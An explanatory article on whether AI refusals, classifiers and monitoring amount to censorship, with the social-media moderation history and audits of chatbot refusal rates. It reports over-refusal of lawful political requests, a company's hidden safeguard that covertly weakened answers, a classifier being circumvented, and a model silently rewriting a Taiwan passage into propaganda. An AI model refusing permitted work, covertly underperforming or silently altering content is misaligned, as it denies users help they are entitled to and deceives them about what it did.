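# AI safety features called censorship: public backlash, evasion and survival

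## What counts as a safety feature, as censorship and as survival?

AI safety features are parts of an AI product that keep it from helping people do harm, or that make harm easier to trace. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, and a separate program may cut the answer off if the chatbot starts to give one. An image generator may hide a mark in its pictures, and a company's staff may investigate an account that seems to be running a fraud. The companies that sell large language models, the systems behind chatbots, built many of these features voluntarily, and laws increasingly require some of them. Critics often call the features censorship, or surveillance when someone reads users' conversations, and many suspect a political motive.

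Whether the charge of censorship is accurate is a separate question from how it affects safety features. Both questions quickly get confused because people use "censorship" to mean at least three different things, and because companies have often only changed the features they supposedly dropped.

### Four kinds of feature

| Feature | What it does | Where it sits | Who can see it working |
|---|---|---|---|
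| Refusal | The model declines to answer, because of its training or because a filter imposes it | In the model, or in a filter around it | The user sees the refusal, but often not where it came from |
| Content filter | Software separate from the model blocks or replaces inputs or outputs | Between user and model, in both directions | The company; the user only if the product shows a notice |
| Watermark or provenance label | A watermark is a hidden pattern that a detector can find; a label is a visible notice or attached data saying that AI made or altered the content | In or on the output, after it leaves the model | Whoever has the detector, for a watermark; anyone who looks, for a label |
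| Monitoring | Automated systems or people review conversations for signs of misuse or danger | Alongside the conversation and after it | The company; the user mostly when it acts against an account |

Usage restrictions are contract terms and policies that forbid certain uses of a model but don't block them by themselves. Over-refusal means refusing a lawful and harmless request, and much of the dispute is about how often it happens.

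Companies combine safety features because each one sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from a group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards so that one failure does less damage.

Suppose a graduate student asks Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, how changing a virus's surface protein would affect which cells the virus can enter. Anthropic's safeguards begin before the student types anything. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company writes a usage policy, tests it with outside experts, and trains the model to decline some requests and handle sensitive ones with care.

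Classifiers then screen the question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines them as smaller automated AI systems that detect requests for risky tasks or harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they review everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so an attached paper can trigger them even when the typed question would not. If the biology classifier is triggered, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, and the student sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied. Other classifiers block requests entirely, so an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no answer from any model.

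If no classifier fires, the model may still decline because of its training. Anthropic can also steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (text the model receives before the conversation), and its description of this step doesn't mention telling the user. A classifier can also stop an answer halfway through. Later, monitoring software summarizes conversations and looks for patterns across an account that no single message would reveal, and the company may warn or ban the account's owner. If the student had asked another product for a picture, the file might also carry a watermark or provenance tag, which can help investigators after an incident, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

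These layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes a classifier block from the model's own refusal, but both reach the developer's program as the same signal, "refusal". Another field names the classifier, but it can be empty. If the block comes before the first word of a streamed answer, the weaker model's reply simply begins, and the switch shows only in the response's record of which model answered. Control over the layers also varies between users. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) notes that programmers who called Google's Gemini could turn off most of its safety filters, while people using the app could not.

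Anthropic once deliberately hid a safeguard from users. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety document disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers protested within hours, and that by the next day the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Most of the anger she quotes is about receiving a worse answer without knowing it, or about one company keeping the best tools for itself, and hardly anyone seems to have used the word censorship.

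### Three meanings of censorship

In state censorship, the plainest case, a government forbids or punishes speech, or orders a company to suppress it. Noels and colleagues cite China's rules for generative AI, which require systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". In the United States, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny. Courts presume such a law unconstitutional unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026).

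Most complaints about chatbots concern private restriction, in which a company declines to produce or carry speech that the law allows. This may be unwise or unfair, but it does not violate the First Amendment, which provides that "Congress shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech. The Fourteenth Amendment extends the ban to the states, and neither amendment mentions private parties.

The Supreme Court applied the point in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. A private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels suspended two producers who had made a film critical of it, and they sued. New York City had chosen the non-profit and the state regulated it heavily, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that neither fact made it an arm of government. A private body can count as one if it exercises a power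 that only the state has traditionally held, though "very few" functions qualify. It can also count if it acts as the government's agent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion* notes. The majority kept the category narrow to protect liberty, reasoning that if opening one's property to speakers brought constitutional duties, an owner would have to admit every speaker or none.

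An AI company with a government contract is therefore still a private speaker in most of what it does, and it may have speech rights of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court held that social media platforms' choices about which views to convey are expressive, so a law that overrides those choices can infringe the platforms' rights. Applying that reasoning to a chatbot's refusals would extend the ruling beyond social media. Courts apply separate tests to compelled speech, such as when a law forces a company to attach labels.

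Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict or permit speech. Although the company carries out the decision, the First Amendment applies if an official forced it to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) traces this rule to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers followed up. The Court said this was in substance "a system of informal censorship", although no one had banned a book.

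In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. Officials may try to persuade a company, however forcefully, but may not coerce it. To tell persuasion from coercion, several courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

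It is hard to tell from outside whether a company changed its safeguards willingly or under government pressure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the company trained a stricter classifier while "working closely with the government", after someone had found a way round the old one. That phrase could describe either willing cooperation or submission to pressure. The company also concedes that its safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. In court, the burden of proof falls on the people whose speech was restricted. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) failed because none could show that the government statements they complained of had probably caused any particular action by a platform.

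### Telling a refusal from censorship

Two research papers from 2025 try to make the distinction measurable. Noels and colleagues sort refusals by form. They asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and distinguished three ways of getting no answer:

- An error refusal is an error message from the system in place of a reply.
- A canned refusal is a preset denial, which the researchers recognise because the identical text comes back for many different people.
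- A generated refusal is any other reply that declines to answer. A second language model, with the person's Wikipedia page to compare against, picks these out.

Error and canned refusals probably come from a filter outside the model, while generated refusals probably come from the model's training and can vary from one attempt to the next. Noels and colleagues call all three "hard censorship". They use "soft censorship" for an answer that leaves out something important, measured as a point that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Both labels can include answers that were not censored. Some generated refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person, and an omission may reflect a short answer.

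Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, define censorship more narrowly, as refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, and leave omissions aside. Their 3,600 test prompts derive from tweets that the platform X removed or withheld and from questions that are sensitive in China, which they recast for other countries. To test why a model refuses, they use a language model to extract the topics of each prompt, then ask only whether the tested model can answer questions about those topics. They reason that a model that still refuses is refusing a subject rather than a harmful request.

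They then compute a "susceptibility" S = 1 − R_c/R_r, where R_r is the refusal rate on the original prompts and R_c is the rate on the masked ones. If a model refused 40% of the originals and 10% of the masked versions, S would be 0.75, meaning its refusal rate fell by three quarters.

The paper is inconsistent about which part of that sum is censorship. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as the sign of censorship, since the political content must have triggered them, but its formal measure counts the refusals that remain. A model that refused every pointed question about a government and accepted every bland topic would therefore count as censoring under the introduction's definition but not under the formula. The rates also exclude nonsensical replies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave such replies to 87% of the masked prompts, so its apparent censorship rate of 27% describes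 only the other 13%.

A deeper problem for both papers is that a model's output does not show the motive behind it. Noels and colleagues concede in a footnote that intent is often impossible to assess, and say they use "censorship" loosely for that reason. They also cite a finding that Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, but not in Traditional ones. The likely cause is that Chinese censors had already shaped the training text. If so, the state's censorship reached users without any decision by the companies that built the models.

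A refusal to answer a political question is not necessarily politically motivated. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) considers an operator who wants a model to refuse propaganda, manipulation and targeted persuasion but to answer everything else about politics. Safety training tends to make models refuse too much, including harmless questions that look dangerous. Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents, the timing of a change, or unequal treatment of requests that differ only in their political side. Anthropic says it tests for such unequal treatment with prompts from opposing viewpoints, though a lopsided result would show that a model is slanted without showing why.

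### Survival and its rival explanations

"Survival" here means what becomes of a feature or law after an attack. There are five outcomes:

- Kept: Anthropic still restricted some help with frontier-model development in autumn 2026, months after the June protest.
- Narrowed: the company lets some vetted organisations use Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions.
- Replaced: a visible hand-off to a weaker model took over from Fable 5's hidden weakening of answers.
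- Removed: in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.
- Restored: a company switches a filter off after complaints and, to take an invented case, switches it on again after a scandal.

The Fable 5 episode appears twice in that list because the restriction on frontier-model work stayed but the method of enforcing it changed. A headline about a company "walking back" a safeguard can refer to a change in either the rule or its enforcement method, so the number of safeguards that survived depends on which of the two is counted.

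When a company removes a safety feature, earlier complaints may have had little to do with the decision. Four other explanations need to be ruled out in every case, and several can be true at once. The feature may have worked badly, which error rates or an admission by the company would reveal. It may have lost the company money or users. A competitor may have done without the feature, in which case the removal should come sooner after the competitor's launch than after the criticism. Or a government may have threatened the company, which letters, contracts and investigations might show.

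The timing suggests that the complaint led Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible. The company reversed itself about a day after release, too soon for much evidence of lost customers, and Goldman reports no government threat or move by a rival. Poor performance is also an unlikely reason, because Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false alarms. Commercial worry is harder to rule out, since the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Critics suspected a commercial motive behind the safeguard itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that it strengthened the case that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

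Reversals get more news coverage than filters that companies keep despite brief complaints, so anyone who collects cases from headlines will overestimate how often the charge of censorship succeeds. Headlines can also miss changes, which biases the count in the other direction. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and critics learned of it from one paragraph in a 319-page document. Two days after release, a changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) recorded that an earlier version had described the original safeguard. Pressure from officials can leave even less evidence; a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website calls informal censorship "often invisible to those silenced". It is better to start from a feature and check its current state in help pages, changelogs and contracts, whether or not the press covered it.

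## How did the charge of censorship move from social media to AI?

Critics of AI safety features took much of their vocabulary from an older dispute about social media. It began in 2016, when false news stories spread on Facebook during the US presidential election and the company faced heavy criticism. Facebook started a fact-checking programme that December (Chan, Ortutay and Riccardi, 2025, *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes*).

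Under the programme, independent news organisations checked viral posts. Catalanello and Sanders (2025) describe the steps for PolitiFact, which had a stake in the programme as one of its original partners. Facebook flagged posts that were spreading fast or that users found suspicious. Fact-checkers picked claims from these posts, investigated them and published an article. If they rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people, attached a warning that linked to the article, and notified people who had shared it. Software then found and labelled similar posts. The fact-checkers could not delete anything, and Facebook exempted politicians' speech.

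Platforms went further in 2020 and 2021. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate, but lifted the block within days. Facebook removed many claims about COVID-19, which for a few months in 2021 included the claim that the virus was man-made. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, both companies suspended Donald Trump's accounts.

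Fact-checkers made none of these decisions, but critics came to treat labels, removals and suspensions as parts of one system. The critics had some good examples, since the laptop was real and Facebook decided in May 2021 to stop removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. These restrictions were private decisions unless officials had forced the companies to make them.

### Were officials behind it?

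Many conservatives believed they had. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, described as an internal group to coordinate its work on false information. The department said the board would have no power over Americans' speech. But it explained the plan badly, and opponents compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department paused the board after three weeks and abolished it in August. The board did very little in that time, but critics still cite it as proof of what officials wanted.

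The Twitter Files offered more evidence. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave several journalists access to the company's internal messages, and they began publishing their findings that December. The messages showed employees arguing over the laptop story, limiting the reach of some accounts, and receiving lists of suspect posts from the FBI. Matt Taibbi, who wrote the first instalment, said he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision. Requests came from both parties. Jamie Raskin, a senior Democrat, entered into a House Judiciary Committee hearing record several articles reporting that Trump's administration and other Republicans had asked platforms to take posts down.

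The case about COVID-19 posts was stronger. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company Meta, told Congress in August 2024 that senior officials under President Joe Biden had pressed the company to "censor" some of these posts. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) had already announced a report in which the committee's Republicans alleged that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon changed their rules in 2021 in response to White House criticism.

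*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) left open whether such pressure was unconstitutional. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials, and in July 2023 a district judge barred much of the government from urging platforms to remove lawful speech. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court threw it out by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

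To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. These plaintiffs wanted an order to prevent future harm, so they had to show that a particular official would probably soon cause a particular platform to restrict them. The majority found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate, had restricted some of the posts before officials contacted them, and were under much less pressure by the time of the lawsuit. Three dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff had shown enough to have standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook. The majority did not decide whether officials' efforts to persuade platforms amounted to coercion, which left the charge of censorship unresolved.

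### Why Meta dropped its fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg adopted much of the critics' language. In a video transcribed in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025), he said Meta had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". It would replace its US fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write, and drop some restrictions on discussing immigration and gender. It would also limit its automated filters to illegal and serious violations, and require higher confidence before they removed anything. He admitted this was a trade-off and that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

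He gave different reasons for the two main changes. He criticized the filters for making mistakes, saying that if they wrongly removed even 1% of posts, millions of people would be affected. He called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created, but gave no figures for this. He used the word "censorship" throughout, although only Meta's own systems and staff removed posts.

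Neil Brown, president of the institute that owns PolitiFact, replied that "Fact-checkers never censored anything." That is slightly overstated, because when they rated a lawful post false, Meta showed it to fewer people. This is a private restriction, though much milder than removal. Not all free-speech groups saw the programme as censorship. EFF welcomed the effort to reduce automated mistakes but suggested that fact-checking could be a "non-censorship" tool against false claims. FIRE, another US free-speech group, said Meta's changes closely followed its own recommendations.

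The evidence on trust was also mixed. Meta reported in 2021 that 63% of surveyed users who had seen its warnings thought the company applied them fairly. Catalanello and Sanders also cite a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which warning labels reduced belief in false news by nearly 13%, and sharing of it by nearly 17%, among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

The US programme ended in April 2025. Political pressure is the most likely main cause. Trump had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg, and a few weeks before the announcement Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Communications Commission, accused Meta of joining a "censorship cartel". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Carr's letter also warned that the government might review Meta's moderation. An incoming regulator's accusation with a possible consequence attached is close to what courts look for in jawboning cases.

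When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump said "Probably". This is weak evidence of Zuckerberg's motives, since Trump could not know them and may have liked the credit. The timing and Meta's other moves are stronger evidence. Chan and colleagues report that Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and that Zuckerberg dined with Trump and put a Trump ally on Meta's board. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told them the changes fitted a pattern of powerful people "kowtowing to the president".

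The other explanations from the previous section also have some support. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer described the announcement as a way of repositioning Meta for the new administration, which is both a commercial and a political motive. Errors are a plausible reason for loosening the filters, but they don't explain well why Meta dismissed fact-checkers only in the United States. It kept similar arrangements in about 119 other countries, though it said it wanted to refine Community Notes at home first.

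### What happened to errors, harmful posts and false claims

Meta's own figures suggest that it did make fewer mistakes. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by half, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75%. About one in ten removals worldwide was still wrong, according to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, although wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. In July 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that owners could often appeal only to AI.

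Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people saw on Facebook at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed this partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, the trade-off Zuckerberg had described. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives 0.20–0.21% for the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the policy changes.

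The new policy probably doesn't explain all of that rise. Meta attributed the increase during 2026 to events in the world. It attributed an earlier increase largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers, so the figures may not be fully comparable. Nudity on Facebook fell over the first half of 2026 because Meta used language models to find more of it.

Meta and its critics disagree more sharply about hate speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta rejects the claim that its 2025 policy changes increased antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

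Volunteers propose Community Notes and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Unlike a fact-check, a note does not reduce the post's reach. This removes the feature of fact-checking that came closest to censorship, but it also weakens the remedy, because a false post can keep spreading just as fast.

By September 2026 Meta had more than 1.4 million Community Notes contributors in the United States but had published only about 50,000 notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares this with the 49.34 million fact-checking labels that Meta applied in the European Union during 2025. Most of the difference probably arises because Meta's software can apply one fact-check to many near-identical posts, while each post needs its own note.

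Meta says that notes now outnumber the old US fact-checks by two to one. That is hard to reconcile with the European figure unless Meta counts only original fact-checks, not copies. The notes also cover different claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on just 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025. The rate for X (formerly Twitter) was 20.5%. Meta replied that its programme was newer and needed time.

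Mantzarlis, a former director of the International Fact-Checking Network, then collected 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that about a quarter concerned US politics. Many offered opinions or unneeded context, but some corrected politicians, which the old programme had not allowed.

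Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has not determined whether Community Notes work. In March 2026, its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* expressed "serious doubts" about the notes' speed and number, but the Board had too little data to evaluate the US programme. When Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September, the Oversight Board (2026) urged the company not to treat them as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

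Meta has replaced its fact-checking program with Community Notes in the United States but kept fact-checking elsewhere, at least for now. It renewed its foreign fact-checking contracts for 2026 with less money, and fact-checking continues in Latin America during the test. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* confirms that the company still deletes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

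### From users' posts to models' answers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a member of Meta's board, applied the charge to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that the pressure to police hate speech and misinformation was moving directly from social media to AI. Fortune (2023) reported his view that restricting even "egregiously terrible" content would start a "slippery slope" towards demands for more suppression. He accepted that any platform needs some limits, such as on incitement to violence, and gave no example of AI censorship that had gone too far.

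By December 2024, Andreessen could point to Google's image generator, which had drawn a Black George Washington. He said that AI companies "were born to be censorship machines" and, according to the conservative campaign site MRC Free Speech America (2024), that many social media censors had gone on to work in AI. Hiring records could test whether they had, but not what they did in their new jobs. UnHerd (2024) also quotes him calling political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than control of social media, because AI would come to run schools, health care and government.

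In February 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report on Track F, a National Science Foundation programme that funded research on misinformation. The report drew on grant materials and researchers' emails. The Washington Times (2024) gives the total funding as nearly $40 million, including $750,000 for WiseDex, a University of Michigan tool to help platforms find posts that broke their rules. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biden’s AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024) says that in some of these documents, researchers said Americans could not tell fact from fiction online. The investigators also quoted material describing WiseDex as a way for platforms to outsource the responsibility of censorship, so critics were not the only ones to use that word.

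Hours after publishing the report, the committee subpoenaed the foundation for not producing the "highest priority" documents, as the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) reported. Democrats on the House science committee called the report an attempt to intimidate scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024). Track F was about using AI to moderate what people post, not about what a chatbot may say.

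The December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, made that second claim. It alleged that the Biden administration had pressed AI companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs", and that companies had let the government inspect models before release. It relied heavily on public policies and announcements. In the passages that critics usually quote, officials make requests and companies agree, but there is no threat. In March 2025 the committee's chairman asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the administration, which might contain evidence of a threat.

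Harriet Hageman, a Republican congresswoman who served on the panel behind both reports, makes the critics' case most fully in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman 2026). She argues that officials used the pandemic to police lawful speech through private companies, and that the people silenced had almost no way to fight back. In her account, the government then paid for AI that could do the same work "at scale", while pushing AI developers to build its own values into their models. A Senate Commerce Committee document likewise warns that officials who had focused on social media were "setting their sights" on AI. If most people come to rely on a few models for information, a bias in those models could be harder to notice than a deleted post and would affect far more people. On this view, Congress should act before the habit is established.

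Researchers and fact-checkers dispute the history behind this case. They say platforms set their own rules, a label adds speech, and the new system suppresses accurate information too. Mündges, who coordinates a European network of fact-checkers, argues that requiring agreement across political camps lets partisans veto correct notes they dislike. These replies are stronger on fact-checking than on the COVID-19 removals, where Zuckerberg himself says officials pressed him. They also don't settle whether AI companies' own rules are slanted.

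### How "safety" came to cover three different dangers

The dispute spread easily because "AI safety" had come to mean several things. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces the change. About ten years earlier, researchers had used the phrase for the fear that an advanced AI might develop its own goals and destroy civilisation. As companies began to use AI in policing, lending and hiring, ethicists warned that it treated people unfairly because of their race or sex. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, developers also had to stop their products from generating slurs, conspiracy theories and instructions for weapons. Companies called most of this work safety, and social media companies already called their moderation departments "trust and safety".

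Companies used the same tools, training and filters, against dangers that have little in common. A user may get much the same apology when a model refuses to tell a racist joke as when it refuses to give a recipe for nerve gas, so someone who has seen a silly refusal about a joke has some reason to doubt a serious one. When Google's attempt to avoid racial bias produced absurd pictures of American history, critics on the right took it as a sign that safety work in general was political. Musk went further and, as Axios describes it, tried to redefine AI safety as removing the limits on offensive speech.

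Andreessen had already listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" together as enemies in an October 2023 manifesto, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports. The December 2024 House report similarly put efforts against biased outputs beside government inspection of new models. Inspectors may check whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks, which has little to do with anyone's political opinions.

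Some members of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the research on catastrophic risk, had worried about this in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They argued that if companies called blocking swear words and celebrity faces "AI safety", the public would see safety as a show to protect companies from lawsuits and would dismiss warnings about catastrophe too. One suggestion was that companies should admit when they were avoiding legal trouble. Others in the movement doubted that many people confused the two, and pointed out that the quarrel between researchers on bias and researchers on catastrophe began long before the filters.

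The worry has proved partly right, since prominent critics now attack both kinds of work together, but their legislation is more selective. In June 2026 Rep. Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act. According to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), the bill would let Americans sue federal employees who press an AI company to suppress or alter outputs because of the viewpoint they express. It would forbid officials even to "encourage" such changes, a stricter rule than the Supreme Court's ban on coercion, and would bar them from collecting users' prompts in order to penalise lawful expression. On its face it would apply equally to an official who wanted a model to be less "woke", the aim of a Trump order that Hageman cites with approval. It would not cover refusals that a company chooses for itself,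 and an official who asked a company to block instructions for making a pathogen would probably be safe from a lawsuit, because that request is not based on viewpoint.

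## Do AI models refuse lawful political speech, and is there a slant?

AI models do refuse some lawful political requests. Tests since 2025 have found refusal rates from zero to more than half, depending on the model and the request. Refusal is different from slant, where the model answers but favours one side. A model can refuse both sides equally, or answer everything and consistently favour one side, so its refusal rate can't show whether it is biased.

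### Controversial requests

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that promotes free expression, has tested chatbots since February 2024. For its October 2025 audit, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent eight models the same 64 prompts, on topics including transgender athletes in women's sport, the origin of COVID-19 and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. The researchers asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

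| Model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All refused | All refused, February 2024 | "Free-speech culture" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested | 65% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% | not tested | 58% |
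| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral) | 0% | 7% | 5% | not tested | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 21% | 20% | 20% | not tested | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% | not tested | 22% |

The six Western models supplied every argument the researchers asked for, but sometimes refused to help a user spread one of these views. The two Chinese models refused to give arguments only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

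Refusals fell at all three companies that the think tank had tested in 2024, when Anthropic's model refused every request for a Facebook post. The researchers used more prompts the second time, so the two years aren't strictly comparable, but the falls at Anthropic and Google are probably too large for the change in prompts to explain. Meta reported that in its own tests, refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. Several companies had by then announced that they wanted their models to refuse less.

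The think tank ranks the models by the last column of the table, which measures much more than refusals. Only 16 of the 66 available points depend on the prompts. The rest reward things like clear terms of use, openness about training data and support for many languages. Mistral's model came sixth although it refused almost nothing. Grok 4 came first partly because it scored highest on terms of use, and xAI's terms had no specific rules on hate speech or disinformation.

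The researchers chose the topics by consensus because people were arguing about them, so these rates, including Claude's 27%, describe hard cases rather than everyday political questions. They sent each prompt only once, in English and with no follow-up, and a single refusal changes a model's rate by about 1.6 points. The rates combine both sides of each dispute, so they can't show whether a model refused one side more than the other.

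### Ordinary political material

Refusals are much rarer when researchers don't deliberately choose controversial topics. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues published a companion test by two Princeton researchers, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro, who drew 50 headlines at random from 30 US news outlets, ranging from the *New York Times* to Infowars. AI models turned the headlines into 264 opinion questions, such as whether the government should keep funding public broadcasting. Greene and Shapiro then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 to argue each side of every question twice, once as a direct answer and once as a social media post. The four models refused none of the 4,224 requests.

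*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Because the text never changes, the researchers can track a model's refusals over time. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

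Wikipedia is lawful and mostly neutral, so nearly all of these look like over-refusals. But asking a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia is odd, and some refusals may have had nothing to do with the page's subject. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. That reason is sometimes doubtful, since GPT-4.1 gave it for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

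A model with a low average refusal rate can also refuse often on a few subjects. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that Chinese censors restrict, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Noels and colleagues found a similar pattern in an audit of 14 models from 2024 that asked about political figures. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, but two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused most often about Chinese figures, and two Russian models refused most often about Russians. Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

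Some companies seem to have been most cautious about politics in their home countries, where a scandal or a regulator could hurt them most, but many other models showed no such pattern. The count of refusals also includes some mistakes. For example, the evaluating model recorded a refusal when Gemini replied that there were two prominent people called Michael Collins.

### Refusals that look like answers

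Dai and colleagues warn that models can also withhold content without explicitly refusing. A model may summarise a text that the user asked it to repeat, cut out the unpleasant parts, or promise the whole text and stop halfway. AI Watchman's refusal rates don't count these replies. GPT-5 gives partial answers more often than GPT-4.1 did, in line with OpenAI's stated plans, so the fall in the refusal rate from 3.9% to 1.2% probably overstates how much more the newer model will answer.

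The researchers call such replies deceptive. That seems too harsh for a reply openly labeled as a summary. The term fits DeepSeek better, because when they asked it to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it instead produced a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China", with no sign that it had changed anything.

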